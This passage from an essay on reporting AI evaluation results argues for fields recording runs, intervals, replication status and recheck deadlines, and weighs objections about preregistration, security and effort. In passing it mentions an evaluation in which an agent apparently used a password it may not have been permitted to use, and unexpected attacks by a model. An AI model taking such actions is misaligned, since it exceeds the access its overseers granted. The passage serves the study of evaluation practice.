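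The field for what else was tried serves the same purpose as ATLAS's search range, and it can change how a reader interprets the interval. If the developer had run all three tasks before deciding which to write about, one event in 120 runs would be a fairer summary than one in 40, and the interval would be 0.1% to 4.6%. Under existing guidance, evaluators should record changes to a test, but such a record can easily omit an abandoned task.

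The status is the field that the ATLAS paper lacked. It would change to "rerun", with the new count beside it, when someone repeats the same test on the same model, and to "replicated" only if a different team or a new test also finds the behaviour. If a second team sees nothing in 150 scenarios, the finding stays unreplicated and the 150 clean runs are added to the report. The developer shouldn't withdraw an existence claim because of those runs, since the original transcript still shows what the agent did. It should withdraw the claim if, for example, someone discovers that the task's instructions had allowed the agent to use the password. For a rate claim, the new data would replace or narrow the old estimate.

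The replication trigger and the deadline replace the collider's schedule, which determined when the diphoton excess would be rechecked. They are the easiest fields to fill in dishonestly, since a developer can promise a recheck and never do it. If the deadline is public, outsiders can at least see when it has passed.

### Objections to heavier reporting

The most important readers of an evaluation report are the few who will recheck the result or make a decision based on it, and they need the details even if everyone else skips them. Bowley could correct the posts that turned METR's uncertain estimate into an 18% productivity boost because METR had published the interval and its warning about selection. Those posts and the 750 GeV excess support the objection that readers ignore labels, and a label will probably do little to restrain people who want a striking result.

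Preregistration does not suit exploratory work well. Nobody could have registered a plan to count attacks like the one by Mythos 5, because nobody expected them. Developers also often judge risk by weighing many kinds of evidence together, and that judgment is hard to reduce to a rule in advance. Reed and colleagues accept this and suggest that developers publish examples of results that would indicate a higher risk, while remaining free to change their interpretation. STREAM allows a developer to register its plan privately with a credible outside body.

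The simplest way to handle a surprising finding is to leave the discovery unregistered and preregister the recheck. By then the evaluators know what behaviour they are looking for and can set the count, the scenarios and the stopping rule in advance. Preregistration would still not correct a bad test, such as Apple's impossible River Crossing puzzles.

Security is a stronger reason to leave details out. A report on a test of biological weapons knowledge could contain dangerous answers, and a report on ways around a model's safeguards could teach readers to use them. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test useless. ISED therefore recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the model's developer. Under STREAM, a developer can give the sensitive details to an independent party, which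 then vouches for them in the report.

Readers then have to trust that party, and a developer may call a detail dangerous when it is only embarrassing or commercially valuable. But an attacker would learn nothing useful from most fields in the model report, such as the number of runs, the interval, the status and the date of the recheck. The developer would mainly need to withhold transcripts and prompts, and could still say who holds them.

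Longer reports also take time to write, often just before a release. Reuel and colleagues, who note that evaluators have not widely adopted earlier forms and checklists, fill in their own cards automatically from public records. This reduces the work, but software cannot recover an abandoned test that nobody recorded. McCaslin and colleagues offer a three-page template. The nine fields above would fit on one page, and an evaluator who logged each run would already have most of the entries.
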